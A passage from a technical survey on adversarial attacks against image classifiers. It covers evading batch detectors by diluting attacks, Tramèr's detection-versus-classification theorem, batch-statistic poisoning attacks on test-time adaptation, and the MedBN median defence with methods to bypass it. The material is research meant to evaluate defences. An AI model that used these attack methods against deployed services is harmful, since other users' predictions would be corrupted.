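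Diluting the attack with clean images takes less effort. In this example, even with a perfect reference set, it takes about 11 queries to produce a shift of two standard errors if all are adversarial, 1,100 if 10% are, and 27,000 if 2% are. An attacker who prepares an image on a copy of the network may need only one query. Dilution takes longer for attacks that must query the service thousands of times, such as Square Attack, so a batch test is more likely to catch them.

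### Why strong detection implies strong classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at budget $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. The detector is robust on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either flags or correctly labels every version within $\epsilon$.

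Suppose an attacker has changed a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, giving $\hat x$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search can always succeed, because the clean image is within $\epsilon/2$ of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the clean one, so its label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

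The search would take far too long for the theorem to provide a usable classifier. Detection could still be easier than robust classification for a computer with limited time. Tramèr considers this unlikely to explain strong results, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. Adversarially trained networks can already classify all their attacked *training* images correctly, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in his comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

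The theorem can be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. A detector's robust accuracy is at least 1 minus the sum of its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks at 8/255 with 1% false alarms, and the classifier is 95% accurate. If these figures held for every possible attack, they would imply a classifier with at least 93% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best such classifier trained without extra data had about 79%.

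He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier far better than any known. The Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues, for example, implied at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best classifier had 59%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that didn't target them. But passing the check doesn't make a detector safe. *The Odds are Odd* implied a plausible 66% at 4/255, but an adaptive attack evaded it completely.

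Tramèr's definition covers detectors that judge one image at a time, but the same reasoning works if a whole batch counts as one input. Suppose a test accepts clean batches and rejects any batch perturbed by up to 8/255 if more than 20% of its labels are wrong. For batches perturbed by up to 4/255, searching for a nearby accepted batch and using its labels would then get at least 80% of the labels right.

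This check is weaker for batch tests, for two reasons. A classifier that uses the whole batch has more information than one that uses a single image, so the past results of ordinary classifiers are not a fair comparison. Batch tests are also usually measured by their power against particular attacks, which does not guarantee detection for every possible batch. A test that misses batches with one or two adversarial images comes with no claim to detect them, so it does not conflict with the theorem.

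### Changing the label of someone else's image

When a network normalizes with the test batch's statistics, an attacker who contributes some of the images can change the network's prediction for an unaltered image in the same batch.

Suppose a channel has a pooled mean of 2 and a variance of 1.67 in a batch of 200 images. A value of 3 in the victim's image becomes 0.77 after normalization. The attacker then replaces 40 images with ones whose values in this channel are 2.5 higher. The pooled mean rises to 2.5 and the variance to 2.67, so the victim's value becomes 0.31. Similar shifts in many channels and layers can together change the image's predicted label.

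*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* tested an attack of this kind on networks that adapt to corrupted images. The table shows how often, in percent, a chosen victim received the wrong label the attacker wanted when the networks adapted only by replacing their running statistics with those of the test batch.

| Malicious images out of 200 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
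| 5 | – | – | 80.8 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 46.8 | 99.5 |
| 20 | 55.5 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 92.8 | 100.0 | – |

The attacker could also aim for as many errors as possible. Twenty malicious images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet pictures from 47.8% to 79.0%. These are worst-case results, because the attacker knew the network's weights, could see every image in the batch, and could make the malicious images look like anything. When the malicious images had to stay within 8/255 of real pictures, 32 malicious images were still enough for a success rate close to 100% on ImageNet.

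Adversarially trained networks were harder to manipulate, although 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. In these networks, giving the running statistics a weight of 60% lowered the success rate of 20 malicious images to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, assume a less powerful attacker, who knows the original network but not how the service adapts it or what other users submit. Their attack targets only images that carry a certain mark, such as a small patch, and leaves most other labels unchanged. With malicious changes of up to 16/255, it gave the intended wrong label to 79% to 96% of marked images on CIFAR-10 and 88% to 97% on ImageNet, depending on the mark and the adaptation method. The overall mix of predicted labels barely changed, so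 an operator who monitored only that mix would probably miss the attack.

Other defences that use the whole batch could have related problems. FSU scales its noise to the spread across the batch, so an attacker could submit extreme images to increase the noise in everyone else's. An attacker could also disrupt a service that uses a batch detector if unusual images from one user caused it to reject a whole window. Both risks follow from how the methods work, but they still need testing.

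### Normalizing with the median

The mean is easy to manipulate because one extreme value can move it any distance. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, therefore replace it with the median, the middle value of the channel across the batch:

$$\eta_c=\mathrm{median}(z),\qquad \rho_c^2=\mathrm{mean}\big((z-\eta_c)^2\big)$$

The layer subtracts $\eta_c$ and divides by $\rho_c$. It needs no retraining and still cancels a shift that affects all images equally. Park and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls less than half the values can't move the median beyond the range of the rest.

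The table gives percentages for networks that take only their statistics from the test batch. The attacker again tries to make the network give one chosen image a particular wrong label.

| Corrupted dataset | Malicious images out of 200 | Attack success, mean → median | Error without attack, mean → median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 83.9 → 19.2 | 14.9 → 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 91.8 → 2.8 | 40.1 → 40.8 |
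| ImageNet | 20 | 97.8 → 0.4 | 66.6 → 69.6 |

Using the median greatly lowered the attack's success rate and only slightly reduced accuracy, but attackers can still shift the median. If 40 of 200 images have very high values throughout a channel, the batch median lies at the 62.5th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.32 standard deviations too high if those values are Gaussian. With 80 such images, it is 0.97 standard deviations too high. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 19.2% with 40 malicious images to 38.3% with 80.

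The proof doesn't cover $\rho_c^2$ either. $\rho_c^2$ is still a mean, so a single extreme value can increase it without limit and shrink all the normalized values. Park and colleagues also tried a measure of spread based on the median. It resisted attacks well but lowered accuracy substantially.

The median also makes MedBN harder to evaluate. A small change to any value other than the middle one leaves the median the same, so most of its gradients are zero. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that MedBN works mainly by hiding gradients from the attacker. They computed their attack on the original network, with ordinary batch normalization, and the resulting images succeeded against MedBN about 80% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 19.2% in the table, because their victims' images carried the attacker's mark. But the result shows that an attack computed through a defence can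 be weaker than one computed on a smoother version of the same network, so a fair test of MedBN needs both.

They found a similar pattern with a defence that averages the network's weights over time. It lowered the attack's success rate to about 13%, but simple changes to the malicious images raised it to about 41%.

A service can rule out manipulation through batch statistics by using running statistics instead, or by normalizing each user's images separately. The first option loses the correction for shifts in the test data, and the second brings back the problems of small batches with few classes.
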